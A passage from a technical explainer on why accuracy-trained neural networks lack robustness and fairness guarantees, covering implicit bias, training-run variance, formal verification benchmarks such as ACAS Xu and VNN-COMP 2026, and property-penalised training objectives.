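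Other remedies work less often. Reweighting gives the disadvantaged group's positive examples more weight until positive examples make up the same share of both groups.

| Remedy | Qualified people missing from the data | Qualified people labelled unqualified | Both kinds of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Can work | Can work | Can work |
| Equalised odds | Can work | Fails | Fails |
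| Reweighting | Works | Works | Fails |

Equalised odds fails with wrong labels because it also compares how often each group's unqualified members are accepted. When the most accurate classifier accepts a qualified person wrongly labelled unqualified, that counts as a mistake, and such apparent mistakes occur only in the disadvantaged group. The constraint therefore rules out the classifier that the learner should find.

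Reweighting can fail when two biases offset each other in the share of positive labels. Suppose 200 of the 800 people in the disadvantaged group are qualified, the same share as in the other group. If two thirds of the unqualified people are missing from the data and half of the qualified ones have the wrong label, 100 of the 400 people left in the records have a positive label. The share is still a quarter, so reweighting changes nothing. But half of the qualified people now have a negative label, and a slightly stronger bias would lead the learner to reject them all.

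Demographic parity can rule out the correct classifier even when the features identify qualified people perfectly. If half of each group is qualified but half of the qualified people in one group are missing from the data, the correct classifier accepts one third of that group's records and half of the other group's, which violates demographic parity.

The theorem depends on how the bias arises, and Sharma cautions that such simple models cannot fully represent historical and social bias. In particular, the theorem assumes that recruiters overlook qualified people at random. If they mostly overlooked those with career breaks, the records would show few qualified people with career breaks in the disadvantaged group. A classifier could then reject nearly everyone in that group who had taken a break and still nearly satisfy equal opportunity on the records.

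## Which network does gradient descent find?

Francobaldi's third reason is that training algorithms are heuristic and can miss the lowest possible training loss, even with clean and plentiful data. A better optimiser would reach that loss more often, but it would still return only one of the many networks that share it.

### How training can get stuck

Gradient descent cannot get stuck partway down a bowl-shaped loss, but the loss of even a tiny ReLU network is not bowl-shaped. Take f(x) = v·ReLU(wx), with a squared loss and one training example, x = 1 and y = 1. The weights w = 1, v = 1 fit the example exactly, and so do w = 4, v = ¼. In a bowl, the point halfway between two lowest points is also a lowest point. Here the halfway point, w = 2.5 and v = 0.625, gives an output of about 1.56 and a loss of 0.32. If training starts at w = −1, v = 1, the ReLU outputs zero, and a small change to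 either weight does not change that. The gradient is therefore zero, so the weights never move and the loss stays at 1.

A point where the gradient is zero is a stationary point, and in general gradient descent can promise no more than to approach one. Even this promise has conditions. Suppose that the gradient changes by at most β times the distance the weights move, and that the step size η is at most 1/β. Each step then lowers the loss by at least (η/2)·‖g‖², where g is the gradient. The loss cannot fall below zero, so the decreases over T steps add up to at most the starting loss L₀, and therefore

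smallest ‖g‖² so far ≤ 2L₀/(ηT)

With a starting loss of 2, a step size of 0.01 and 40,000 steps, the gradient's length must have been 0.1 or less at some step. The bound doesn't determine how high the loss was at that step. ReLU networks also violate the smoothness condition that the bound requires, because the slope of a ReLU jumps at zero.

A better algorithm probably could not find the best weights efficiently in every case either. In *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021) proved that deciding whether any weights bring the training error below a given threshold is complete for a class called the existential theory of the reals. This means it is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. A typical problem in the class is to decide whether a polynomial equation in many unknowns has a real solution. The class includes all of NP, and most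 experts believe it is strictly larger.

That proof used architectures chosen to be difficult. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) showed that ordinary fully connected networks are no easier to train. This holds even for networks with two inputs, two outputs and one hidden layer of ReLUs, and for data with only 13 different labels. Some datasets made up entirely of whole numbers can be fitted exactly only with irrational weights, which a computer that stores a fixed number of digits has to approximate. According to *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow, 2024), the problem may not even be decidable for activation functions that go beyond ordinary algebra.

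*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* traces the difficulty to multiplication. During training, the unknown weights of one layer multiply values that depend on the unknown weights of the previous layer, which produces polynomials. Once the weights are fixed and only the input is unknown, those products disappear.

### Missing the optimum is often not the problem

These hardness results are about finding an exact optimum on the worst possible datasets. In practice, training often gets very close to the lowest possible loss. Bertschinger and colleagues point out that a network with more hidden neurons than training examples can fit the examples exactly, provided that no input appears with two different labels. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song proved in 2019 that gradient descent finds such a fit if the network is wide enough, although their proof needs far wider networks than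 people use. On MNIST, the ordinary network of Sanyal and colleagues fitted even the random labels. If gradient descent usually gets close to the lowest possible loss, the fact that it is a heuristic seems a weak explanation for the missing guarantee.

Many networks can reach the lowest training loss, as the example with the bump shows. Which one gradient descent finds depends on its implicit bias, meaning its tendency to reach certain solutions over others that fit equally well. This bias could in principle favour robust networks, and training for accuracy alone would then also produce robustness. For some small networks, researchers have worked out mathematically whether the bias does favour robust solutions.

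### Two ways to fit the same examples

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) studies two-layer ReLU networks that sort inputs into a positive and a negative class. Each input has d features and length √d, so a typical feature is about 1 in size. The inputs are nearly orthogonal, meaning the inner product of any two is small compared with d. No two inputs are more than 2√d apart, so a change of that length can always turn an example of one class into an example of the other. At best, a network can therefore withstand changes of order √d.

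One of their examples, with numbers filled in, shows that such a network exists and that a much worse one fits the data equally well. There are d = 10,000 features and 10,000 training examples. Example i has the value 100 in feature i and zero everywhere else. The first 5,000 are positive and the rest are negative. Both networks have one hidden neuron per example, which adds to the output if its example is positive and subtracts from it if its example is negative.

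In the robust network, neuron i computes ReLU(0.02·xᵢ − 1). This is 1 on example i and 0 on all the others, so the network outputs the correct label, 1 or −1, on every example. To change the predicted label, an attacker has to switch off the active neuron or switch on another, and either requires changing some feature by 50.

In the fragile network, neuron i computes ReLU(0.01·xᵢ), which is also 1 on example i and 0 on the others. Its outputs on the training data are identical to the robust network's, and so is its training loss. But every neuron that is off is exactly at its switching point. Suppose an attacker takes the first example, subtracts 0.02 from each of the first 5,000 features and adds 0.02 to each of the others. The example's own neuron drops from 1 to 0.9998. Each of the 5,000 negative neurons rises to 0.0002, and together they subtract 1 from the output. The output becomes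 −0.0002, which changes the predicted class. The perturbation has length 2, compared with the 50 that the robust network withstands. The same perturbation flips the prediction for every positive example, and its reverse does so for every negative one.

### Why training prefers the fragile network

Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))), which never quite reaches zero. Once a network classifies every example correctly, making all its weights larger lowers the loss further. The weights therefore keep growing, and only their proportions settle down. Lyu and Li, and also Ji and Telgarsky, worked out where the proportions settle for gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If the loss ever becomes small enough that every example must be classified correctly, the proportions approach a stationary point of this problem:

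make ½‖θ‖² as small as possible, subject to yᵢ·f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example

A solution maximises the margin, meaning that it gets the largest possible outputs from weights of a given size. A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for a solution but may not be one.

For a linear classifier, small weights mean that the boundary is far from the nearest example, so maximising the margin also maximises robustness. This no longer holds when the network has a hidden layer. The squared weights sum to 20,004 in the robust network above and 10,001 in the fragile one, so the fragile one is better by this measure.

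Vardi and colleagues prove that the problem is general. Let m be the number of training examples, c the share of the smaller class, and p the largest inner product, ignoring its sign, between two different inputs. If

m ≤ (d + 1)/(3(p + 1))

then every network at such a stationary point has a weakness that all the training examples share. One perturbation z, whose length is at most of order √(d/m)/c, flips all of them. It is a multiple of the sum of the positive inputs minus the sum of the negative ones. For a positive example, the proof goes roughly as follows:

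1. At a stationary point, the weights of each hidden neuron are a combination of training inputs. Neurons that push the output up contain positive examples with a plus sign and negative ones with a minus sign. Neurons that push it down have the signs reversed.
2. The output on every training example is exactly 1 or −1, so no example has anything in reserve.
3. Subtracting z from a positive example lowers the input of every neuron that pushes the output up.
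4. It also raises the input of every neuron that pushes the output down. The first part of the move brings all these neurons at least to their switching points, and the rest raises their total by 2 or more. The output therefore falls from 1 to −1 or below.

The perturbation can be short because it acts through all m examples at once. The sum of m nearly orthogonal vectors of length √d has length √(md). The attacker needs only about 1/m of that sum, a vector of length √(d/m). If p stays below a constant and m grows in proportion to d, this length does not grow. Increasing the number of features from 10,000 to a million would let the best network withstand changes ten times as large, but the trained network would remain vulnerable to changes of about the same size.

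The theorem covers every stationary point of the margin problem, including its best solution, so even a perfect optimiser for that problem would return a fragile network. Here the vulnerability comes from the kind of solution the algorithm tends towards, not from a failure to reach it.

### How far the result reaches

The theorem applies only to two-layer networks trained on small datasets. With 10,000 features and exactly orthogonal inputs, it allows at most 3,333 training examples, so it doesn't cover the case with 10,000 examples. If the inputs are random, the limit is about a dozen. An extension allows larger datasets but limits how many examples can lie exactly on the margin.

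Experiments suggest that these size limits are not essential. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on random inputs with 100 to 1,000 features and up to d^1.5 examples (about 31,600 for 1,000 features). In every setting, a single perturbation much shorter than √d flipped every example whose margin was within 10 per cent of the smallest. These examples made up at least 92 per cent of the data, and all of it in the smallest datasets. Varying the number of hidden neurons from 100 to 8,000 hardly changed the length of the perturbation.

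However, the labels in these experiments were random, so the networks could not learn anything that would help them classify new inputs. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) studies data with a real pattern. The inputs form k clusters with nearly orthogonal centres, and each cluster belongs to one class. The dataset needs only somewhat more than k examples and can be much larger than before. Gradient flow then leads to a network that classifies almost all new inputs correctly, however many neurons it has. But if both classes have a fair share of the clusters, the same perturbation, with size of order √(d/k), changes the network's classification of almost all new inputs. Another two-layer network would be just as accurate and withstand perturbations of size √d/8.

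If the clusters are tight, even a simple nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new input the label of the closest training example, is more robust than the trained network. Frei and colleagues point out that it is also accurate on these data, and that flipping its answer takes a change to the input of order √d. The training data therefore contain enough information to build a robust classifier, but gradient flow does not produce one.

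### Averaged features

These theorems all describe the limit of infinite training time, and Vardi and colleagues had to push the loss below 10⁻³⁰ in their experiments. Ordinary training stops much earlier. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) analyses gradient descent over a finite number of steps, starting from small random weights. On data with k clusters, the weights of every positive neuron come close to a multiple of the average of all the positive cluster centres, and likewise for the negative neurons and negative centres.

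An averaged neuron responds to every cluster in its class, which is enough for accuracy. But an attacker can shift an input slightly in the directions of all the clusters at once, and the effects add up. A robust network uses separate neurons for separate clusters, so an attacker gains little from moving an input slightly towards many other clusters. Li and colleagues prove that, with k clusters, the averaged network withstands changes about √k times smaller than the robust one does, a factor of about 3 for ten clusters and 10 for a hundred.

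The proof requires at least on the order of k¹⁰ features for k clusters, which is unrealistic even for ten clusters. But in an experiment with ten clusters and only 3,072 features, the weights still averaged the cluster centres.

More detailed labels solve the problem in this model. If each training example is labeled with its cluster instead of just its class, the same algorithm learns one cluster per neuron. Adding up the cluster probabilities for each class then gives a two-class network that withstands changes of order √d. This robustness depends on the algorithm's implicit bias as well as the labels, since Li and colleagues also construct a fragile network that fits the detailed labels almost perfectly.

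Li and colleagues also tested this on images. They split the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five and trained one network to tell the two groups apart and another to recognise all ten classes. When they used both networks for the two-group task, the one trained on ten classes kept more of its accuracy under attack. The same was true on MNIST, where the task was to tell odd digits from even ones.

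### When the bias favours robustness

The implicit bias of training can also favour robustness. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) analyses a network with two ReLUs and two training examples, one labelled negative at −1 and one labelled positive at 1. The most robust boundary lies halfway between them, at 0. Once both examples are classified correctly, gradient descent with small enough steps converges to this boundary, but very slowly.

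The two neurons have weights w₁ and w₂ and constants b₁ and b₂, and the boundary lies at

x* = (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂)

The numerator settles at a value that depends on the initial weights and is almost never exactly zero. The denominator keeps growing, but each step is proportional to e^(−output), so the steps shrink as the network becomes more confident. After t steps, the denominator has grown in proportion to ln t, so the boundary's distance from 0 shrinks like 1/ln t. If that distance is 0.1 after 1,000 steps, it reaches 0.05 after about a million steps and 0.025 after about 10¹².

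In this case the delay does little harm, because when the boundary is at 0.1, both examples are already at least 90 per cent of the greatest possible distance from it. The delay matters more if training begins with the boundary close to one of the examples. Smorodinsky and colleagues think larger networks are unlikely to converge faster, since the same slow process can occur in part of a larger network, but have not proved this.

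They also describe Min and Vidal's result that, on clustered data, gradient flow can find a provably robust network if a polynomial variant replaces the ordinary ReLU. So the same kind of data can lead to a fragile network or a robust one, depending on the activation function or how detailed the labels are. Developers usually choose both for reasons other than robustness, and they cannot tell from the training loss which kind of network they have.

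### Fifty networks from one recipe

The theorems are about small networks, but anyone can test a large one by training it several times with different random seeds, which determine the initial weights and the order of the examples. If the training procedure determined a property, that property would be about the same in every run.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, ran this test on several kinds of model. They trained an image classifier, ResNet-50, 50 times on ImageNet, changing only the seed. They also took BiT, a larger classifier already trained on other images, and trained its final version 30 times, varying the seed and the method of setting the new initial weights. They measured each network's accuracy on ordinary test images and on altered ones. The table gives the average accuracy and, in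 brackets, the standard deviation between runs in percentage points.

| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 runs | BiT, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Strongly pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 networks varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.2 percentage points on a test of 50,000 images. Accuracy on ordinary images also did not reliably predict which networks would do well on the altered ones.

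These alterations are much larger than the small changes in the definition of robustness, and the scores measure average performance, not the worst case. All 50 ResNet-50 networks also did badly on pixelated images, though how badly depended on the seed.

D'Amour and colleagues found even larger differences in how language models treat gender. They trained BERT, an early language model, from scratch five times, and then trained each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The resulting 100 models were about equally accurate, and their ratings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human judgements. To test for stereotypes, the researchers had each model rate how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. They then measured the correlation between how closely a model linked each profession to women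 and the share of women who work in it. This correlation ranged from 0.3 in some models to 0.7 in others. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy ranged from 96.0 to 96.5 per cent and the correlation with real employment from 0.26 to 0.51. On both tasks, a model's accuracy was a poor predictor of how strongly it relied on gender.

This test is close to individual fairness, because the two comparisons differ only in the word for a man or a woman. The evidence for group fairness was weaker. Ten classifiers of skin conditions, which differed only in some of their initial weights, varied more in accuracy on certain skin types than overall. Chance could explain the difference for most skin types, but it was a less likely explanation for one type, which made up about a fifth of the test images.

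### The order of the examples

Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, tested which source of randomness in training affects fairness. They trained small networks to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, using census data on 195,665 people in California. They measured unfairness as the average of the gaps between men and women in true positive rate and false positive rate. They did 50 training runs varying both the initial weights and the order of the examples, 50 varying only the initial weights, and 50 varying only the order.

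Overall performance changed little from run to run, but unfairness varied widely. Changing only the order of the training examples produced about as much variation as changing both the order and the initial weights, while changing only the initial weights produced far less. The researchers also tracked each network's unfairness from epoch to epoch. In two runs with the same order but different initial weights, unfairness rose and fell almost together, with an average correlation of 0.94. In two runs with the same initial weights but different orders, the correlation was 0.04. A second census task and a set of celebrity photographs gave nearly the same result.

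Predictions were least stable for the smallest group in the data, women who earned more than $50,000. The share of them whose prediction changed at least once late in training was almost twice as high as in any other group. Even in a run of 3,000 epochs, ten times the usual number, unfairness kept fluctuating long after accuracy had settled.

The examples a network had seen most recently had the most influence on its unfairness score. Ganesh and colleagues took 1,000 networks from different runs and stages of training and trained them all for one more epoch, with the examples in the same order. Afterwards, the networks' unfairness scores were much closer together.

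So someone can change a network's fairness just by reordering its training data. When the last part of an epoch contained equal numbers of women above and below the income threshold, a single epoch made an ordinary network about as fair as established methods for reducing bias do. With three women below the threshold for every one above it, the network became less fair, while its overall performance changed little. That order also made networks trained with two of the bias-reduction methods less fair.

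One fairness score from one finished network is weak evidence about the training procedure that produced it. Ganesh and colleagues found that the scores from epochs 100 to 300 of a single run had nearly the same distribution as the final scores of 200 separate runs. A developer can therefore estimate the variation without retraining, but can also make a network look fairer by choosing when to stop training.

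## What happens when accurate networks are checked by proof?

A verifier checks one trained network with fixed weights, so differences in robustness or fairness between training runs do not affect the result. It proves the property, finds a counterexample or stops without an answer. If the developer retrains the network, the old proof no longer applies and the check has to start over.

### From bounds to a proof

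The network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) accepts any number x from 0 to 2. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1, so it meets a requirement that the output never exceed 1.5. Nobody can check this by running the network on infinitely many inputs, so a verifier calculates with whole ranges of values.

Interval arithmetic is the simplest method:

1. x lies in [0, 2], so ReLU(x) also lies in [0, 2].
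2. x − 1 lies in [−1, 1], so ReLU(x − 1) lies in [0, 1].
3. The difference is at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2, so f(x) lies in [−1, 2].

This range is correct but too wide to prove the limit of 1.5. An output of 2 would require x = 2 in the first ReLU and x ≤ 1 in the second. Interval arithmetic does not account for both neurons receiving the same x.

Splitting into cases gives the exact range. The first ReLU is always on, because x is never negative. When x ≤ 1, the second is off, so f(x) = x, which ranges over [0, 1]. When x ≥ 1, the second is on, so f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1. Together the two cases give a range of [0, 1], which proves the limit.

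In a larger network, each case involves only linear formulas, so computers can solve it efficiently. But every undecided ReLU can double the number of cases, so k of them can produce up to 2ᵏ cases, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

Modern verifiers put off splitting by enclosing each undecided ReLU between two straight lines. In the example, ReLU(x − 1) is at least x − 1 and at most x/2, so f(x) is at most x − (x − 1) = 1 and at least x − x/2 = x/2, which is never negative. This gives the exact range without splitting. The choice of line matters, because using 0 as the lower line, which is also valid, would show only that f(x) is at most 2.

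In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the true functions add up from layer to layer. If the bounds are too loose, the verifier splits a ReLU or a range of inputs, computes new bounds for each part and continues only with the parts it has not settled. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best verifiers all work roughly this way. The winner, α,β-CROWN, also uses gradient steps to search for the best lines.

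Interval arithmetic is sound, meaning that it never confirms a false property, because the real range always lies inside the computed one. It is not complete, because a complete verifier confirms every true property and interval arithmetic cannot confirm the limit of 1.5. Splitting every undecided ReLU is both sound and complete, given enough time. SobolBox, another competitor in 2026, estimates the output range from samples and a search for extreme values. It is unsound because it can miss a narrow bump like the one in network B and so confirm a false property.

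### How hard the problem is

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a given property is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because anyone who has a counterexample can confirm it by running the network.

To show that it is as hard as anything else in NP, they turned a standard logic problem, 3-SAT, into a network. The problem consists of yes/no variables and a list of clauses. Each clause names three conditions, and at least one of them must be true. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are 1 for true and 0 for false, then

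1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

is 1 when the clause is satisfied and 0 when it is not. The network adds up this value for all n clauses, so its output can reach n only if some input satisfies every clause. Extra ReLUs keep each input close to 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem fast, and with it every problem in NP, which most computer scientists believe to be impossible.

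This construction needs one input for each variable, so it does not rule out fast checks for networks with few inputs. Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Each neuron switches on or off along a flat surface in the input space, and N such surfaces divide a space of n dimensions into at most

C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n)

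regions, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the N neurons. The network is linear in each region, so a verifier can go through them one at a time. With 300 neurons and five inputs, there are at most 20 billion regions instead of 10⁹⁰. With 300 or more inputs, the formula gives 2³⁰⁰ again. The result does not carry over to deep networks in general, because some of them have a number of regions that grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

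### Networks trained on a computed table

Researchers have tested verifiers on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, more than on almost any other system. Its designers described encounters between two aircraft as a mathematical decision problem, computed the best advice for each situation, and stored it in a table. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too much for certified aircraft hardware. An early prototype replaced it with 45 neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes.

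ACAS Xu is a useful test of Francobaldi's argument because its training labels came from a calculated table, which had no recording errors and covered the whole operating range, although only at a finite number of points. Scarce or noisy records therefore can't be the reason if these networks break a rule.

Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two speeds. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. It chooses which of the 45 networks to use based on the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude.

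Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on a single network and others on most of the 45. Their program, also called Reluplex, treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate unknowns that may temporarily not match. It fixes the mismatches one by one, and splits a ReLU into two cases only if five repairs haven't settled it. Splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to decide all the others.

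| Requirement | Proved | Violated | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft far away and slow: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| Other aircraft far away and slow: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| Other aircraft straight ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| Other aircraft near and approaching from the left: strong right turn | 1 | 0 | 0 |
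| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Three other checks for consistent advice | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 171 checks, 130 ended in a proof. Of the 36 violations, 35 were acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so "clear of conflict" can score worst if the system was already advising a turn. The problem was more with the written requirement than with the networks. The remaining violation was a real error, in which the network's output differed from the table it was supposed to reproduce. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

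Robustness varied between inputs to the same network. Katz and colleagues chose five arbitrary inputs and allowed each feature to change by up to 0.1. At three of the inputs, they proved that no such change altered the advice. At the other two, changes of up to 0.05 could alter it, but changes of up to 0.025 could not. They could prove global robustness only for smaller networks.

Verifiers have become much faster since then. Reluplex needed about 110 hours to prove the first property in the table for 41 networks. In the 2026 competition, PyRAT proved it for all 45 in less than three seconds each, though on different hardware. Three verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu checks in the competition, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Most counterexamples concern the requirement that engineers had found too strict. One counterexample shows that a network can advise a strong turn despite a large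 vertical separation, a question Reluplex had failed to settle.

The competition also included 50 new monotonicity checks on these networks, and four verifiers found a counterexample to every one. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received a description of these checks, so it is unclear whether a sensible network should pass them.

### From single decisions to whole flights

None of these properties guarantees that the aircraft will not collide, because that depends on how the aircraft moves after each piece of advice and on what the networks advise a second later.

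*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analysed whole encounters under favourable assumptions. The sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows all advice exactly and immediately, and the other aircraft flies straight at a constant speed. An encounter fails if the two aircraft come within 500 feet (about 150 metres) of each other at the same altitude.

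Their method works backwards from the failures. They rounded the networks' inputs to a grid, so that checking each small region of situations takes only a limited number of network runs. For every group of possible near-collisions, they computed where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, and kept only the positions in which the networks would have given the advice that led there. They repeated this step until no earlier positions were left or until the aircraft were more than 18.5 kilometres apart, where the system is not yet active. If the aircraft got that far apart, the rounded system was unsafe, and they replayed the encounter with the original inputs.

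The search usually took less than a minute to find an encounter in which the original networks failed too. In one encounter, the aircraft had already moved out of the other's path when the networks steered it back in. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near-collision. At that moment the angle to the other aircraft jumped from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

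A proof shows that the rounded system never fails when the aircraft carrying the networks flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. It does not apply to the original networks, which do fail at 964 feet per second.

Random simulation would have been a poor way to find some of these encounters. An earlier evaluation of the system had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, so Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of that size under their own assumptions. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 failures on average, or about one in 88,000 encounters. When they started at different altitudes, the 100 batches contained only about seven failures in total. At that rate, a single batch has a 93 per cent chance of finding none.

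Simulations also missed failures at higher speeds. In 150 million simulated encounters at the same altitude, every aircraft that failed was flying at 452 feet per second or slower, but the backward search found a failure at 882 feet per second.

Training can't be blamed for all of these failures. For example, an aircraft can be too slow to escape by the time the system becomes active, and a longer range might solve that. The analysis also does not separate errors in the networks from errors in the table. But it shows that a system can have over a hundred proved properties and still be unsafe, because nobody had stated the property that mattered as a requirement on the whole flight.

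### Clothes, traffic signs and aircraft parts

Most other checks concern robustness around particular images. Vehicle is a tool that translates written requirements into checks, and its tutorial *Property-Driven Training* uses a small classifier for Fashion MNIST, a collection of greyscale pictures of clothes. The verifier proved the classifier robust around 413 of 500 images (82.6 per cent) at the smallest of four perturbation sizes. The share fell to 29.8 per cent at the second size, 3.8 per cent at the third and zero at the largest.

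Larger perturbations are always harder to withstand, so a percentage of robust images means little without the perturbation size. The right size depends on the application. An image without a proof may still be robust if the verifier ran out of time.

The results for traffic signs are worse. The 2026 competition included three classifiers that store most or all of their weights as +1 or −1 to save memory and energy. They recognised 82 to 96 per cent of German traffic signs correctly. The benchmark checks each classifier on three test images at five perturbation sizes, the largest 15 times the smallest, for a total of 45 checks. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 and could not settle the other nine. No verifier proved any of the 45. The nine test images are a small sample, but the proposers picked them at random.

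Networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft components did better. Collins Aerospace contributed three of them, trained on sensor readings from components wearing out in flight. The 62 checks cover properties including robustness, monotonicity and limits on the output for given ranges of inputs. Seven verifiers gave the same answer on every check, finding that 45 of the properties hold and 17 do not. Most of the robustness and monotonicity checks cover only inputs around individual test points, with changes of 5 to 40 per cent.

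Accurate networks can also pass every check. Another benchmark in the competition contains networks built for computer systems. These networks find entries in a database, estimate how many entries match a query or choose the quality of a video stream. Their predictions must stay close to the right values, and some of the networks must be monotone. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties. The people who proposed the benchmark had adapted both the networks and the requirements for the competition, so this result may overstate how often such networks meet their requirements.

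The competition report's descriptions of these three benchmarks do not mention training for the required properties. Many of the other networks in the report were trained for such properties, so they provide no evidence about training for accuracy alone.

Sivaraman and colleagues found monotonicity violations for up to 98 per cent of the points in one dataset. Their checks were stricter than the aircraft checks because they allowed the monotone features to take any value in their range, while the aircraft checks allow only limited changes.

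### Decisions that depend on race or sex

Fairness checks can go beyond finding single counterexamples and measure how many people a violation affects. Borca-Tasciuc, Guo and colleagues (2022) did this in *Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification* for small networks trained on two datasets often used in fairness research: COMPAS, which contains records of criminal defendants, and Adult, which contains census data on income.

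The method relies on the same division into linear regions as exact verification. Suppose a network decides about people of two races:

1. Fix the race to the first value and compute every region of the other features in which the network answers "yes".
2. Do the same for the second value.
3. Find the parts that belong to only one of the two sets of regions. For anyone in these parts, a change of race alone would reverse the decision.
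4. Add up the probability that a real person falls into one of these parts.

The first three steps are exact and require no test data. The last step requires a distribution of people, which Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues estimated from the datasets and approximated on a grid. If no distribution is available, they use the volume of the parts. In 11 of 16 trials, the same network was fairest by both measures.

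The ordinarily trained networks were unfair in every trial. On COMPAS, changing only race would have changed the decision for a significant number of people, so the violations also occur on inputs that match real people.

Deleting race from the inputs would reduce this measure to zero, but a postcode can reveal much the same information. Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues measure such indirect preferences separately, by comparing how often a single set of rules accepts people from each group.

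The method works only for networks with few inputs. A grid that divides each of 11 continuous features into 10 parts has 100 billion cells. Categorical features cause the same problem, because the method runs through every combination of their values.

### How large a network can be

The 2026 competition best shows what verifiers can now handle. Each check consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the organisers run all the programs on rented computers of similar cost. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main track, or 94 per cent, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck, a verifier that its developers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

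These totals do not measure how often networks violate their requirements, because the people who propose a benchmark also choose its difficulty. For one set of image classifiers, they discarded every image for which a quick attack found a counterexample or a quick calculation found a proof. Some other checks use artificial networks with a known answer and serve only to expose faulty verifiers.

The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, compared with about 13,000 in each ACAS Xu network. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of VGG-16's robustness properties. Some of these allow changes to only a single pixel, while others allow small changes to the whole image.

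The difficulty of a check depends on how much the input is allowed to change, as well as on the size of the network. If the allowed changes are small enough, nearly all the ReLUs in a large network stay either on or off, and few cases are left to check. Larger changes leave more ReLUs undecided, so a much smaller network can be harder to check. The traffic-sign classifiers have fewer than 2 million weights, but nine of their 45 checks remained unresolved.

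Time-outs are also common among the hardest properties. In one benchmark, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 checks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, even though the classifiers had been trained to be easier to verify. These unsettled checks can bias a violation rate in either direction. Counting them as violations overstates the rate if most of the properties hold, and leaving them out distorts it if violations are easier to find than proofs.

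*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) reports that verifiers can prove robustness for networks with more than a million neurons, but that networks with more than a few million remain a challenge. It adds that most proofs assume exact arithmetic, so rounding errors on a real computer can invalidate them.

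## Does adding the property to the training objective give a guarantee?

If a network fails a check, its developers can add the missing property to the training objective and train again. The new objective is the average, over all training examples, of

task loss + λ · (worst violation of the property near the example)

The task loss is the usual prediction error, and λ is a weight the developers choose. Adding the property to the objective addresses the first of Francobaldi's three causes, because the objective no longer measures only prediction quality.

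The hiring example, with recorded scores of 70 for men and 60 for women and a tolerance of 2 points, shows what the weight does. If the model's scores differ by g, the best choice is 65 + g/2 for men and 65 − g/2 for women, so the objective is

(5 − g/2)² + λ · max(g − 2, 0)

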